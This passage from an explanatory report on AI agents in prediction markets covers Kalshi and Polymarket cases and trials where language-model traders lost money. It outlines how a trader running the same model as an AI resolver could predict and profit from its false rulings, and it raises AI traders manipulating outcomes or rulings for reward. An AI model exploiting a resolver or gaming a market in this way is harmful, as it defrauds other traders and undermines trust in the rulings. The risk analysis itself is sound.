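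A trader running the same model as the resolver might be able to profit from its mistakes without influencing it. The trader could ask its own copy the question to predict whether the resolver will rule falsely. If an event didn't happen and "yes" contracts cost 5 cents, an AI that expects a mistaken "yes" could buy 10,000 of them for $500 and receive $10,000 if that ruling came. Traders who know the facts would be selling, which would keep the price low. This would be harder if the operator kept its model, prompt and sources secret, or had a person review rulings that contradicted the market price.

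Kota also found that the voting models gave both right and wrong rulings on 67 of 486 markets with several possible outcomes, even though the evidence was shared. An AI could search thousands of markets for such contradictions more easily than a person could.

### What has happened in live markets?

As of early October 2026, there appears to be no documented case of an AI system manipulating a live market to increase its reward. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of language-model traders, describes tacit collusion and harmful similarity between strategies as plausible risks, not as observed events. The late bursts of Bitcoin trading around Polymarket's five-minute contracts may well have come from automated traders, but the trading records don't show what kind of software placed the orders or whether it chose the strategy itself.

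The closest case is a program on Kalshi that repeatedly bought contracts on Zohran Mamdani becoming the 2028 Democratic presidential nominee for 0.2 cents and sold them for 0.1 cents, roughly every four seconds for almost two months. Protos' *Suspicious Kalshi bot shuts down amid wash trading claims* reports that some observers suspected wash trading, which creates false volume through trades that transfer no real risk. Others suggested a bug or an attempt to qualify for faster access to the exchange. Nobody has shown that the program was an AI system or that it was trying to change the price. One firm claimed to have made about $30 a day by trading against it.

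Most of the evidence on AI traders whose operators are known shows poor results. In *Prediction Arena* (2026), six leading language models each traded $10,000 of real money on Kalshi from 12 January to 9 March 2026, and nobody could overrule their trades. *Beyond Forecasting* reports that all six lost between 16 and 31 per cent of their starting money. It also cites a test in which leading models gave probabilities about as good as the market's but still failed to break even.

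These losses suggest that early 2026 models couldn't reliably make money by trading, but they are weak evidence about the risk of gaming. The most profitable strategies above depend on special access to the events, which the models didn't have. Four newer models began a separate trial on 6 March, but the reported results cover only three days of simulated trading in which every order went through. Neither trial gave the models a chance to change an outcome or influence a ruling, so even if none of them manipulated anything, that wouldn't show what they would do if they had the chance.
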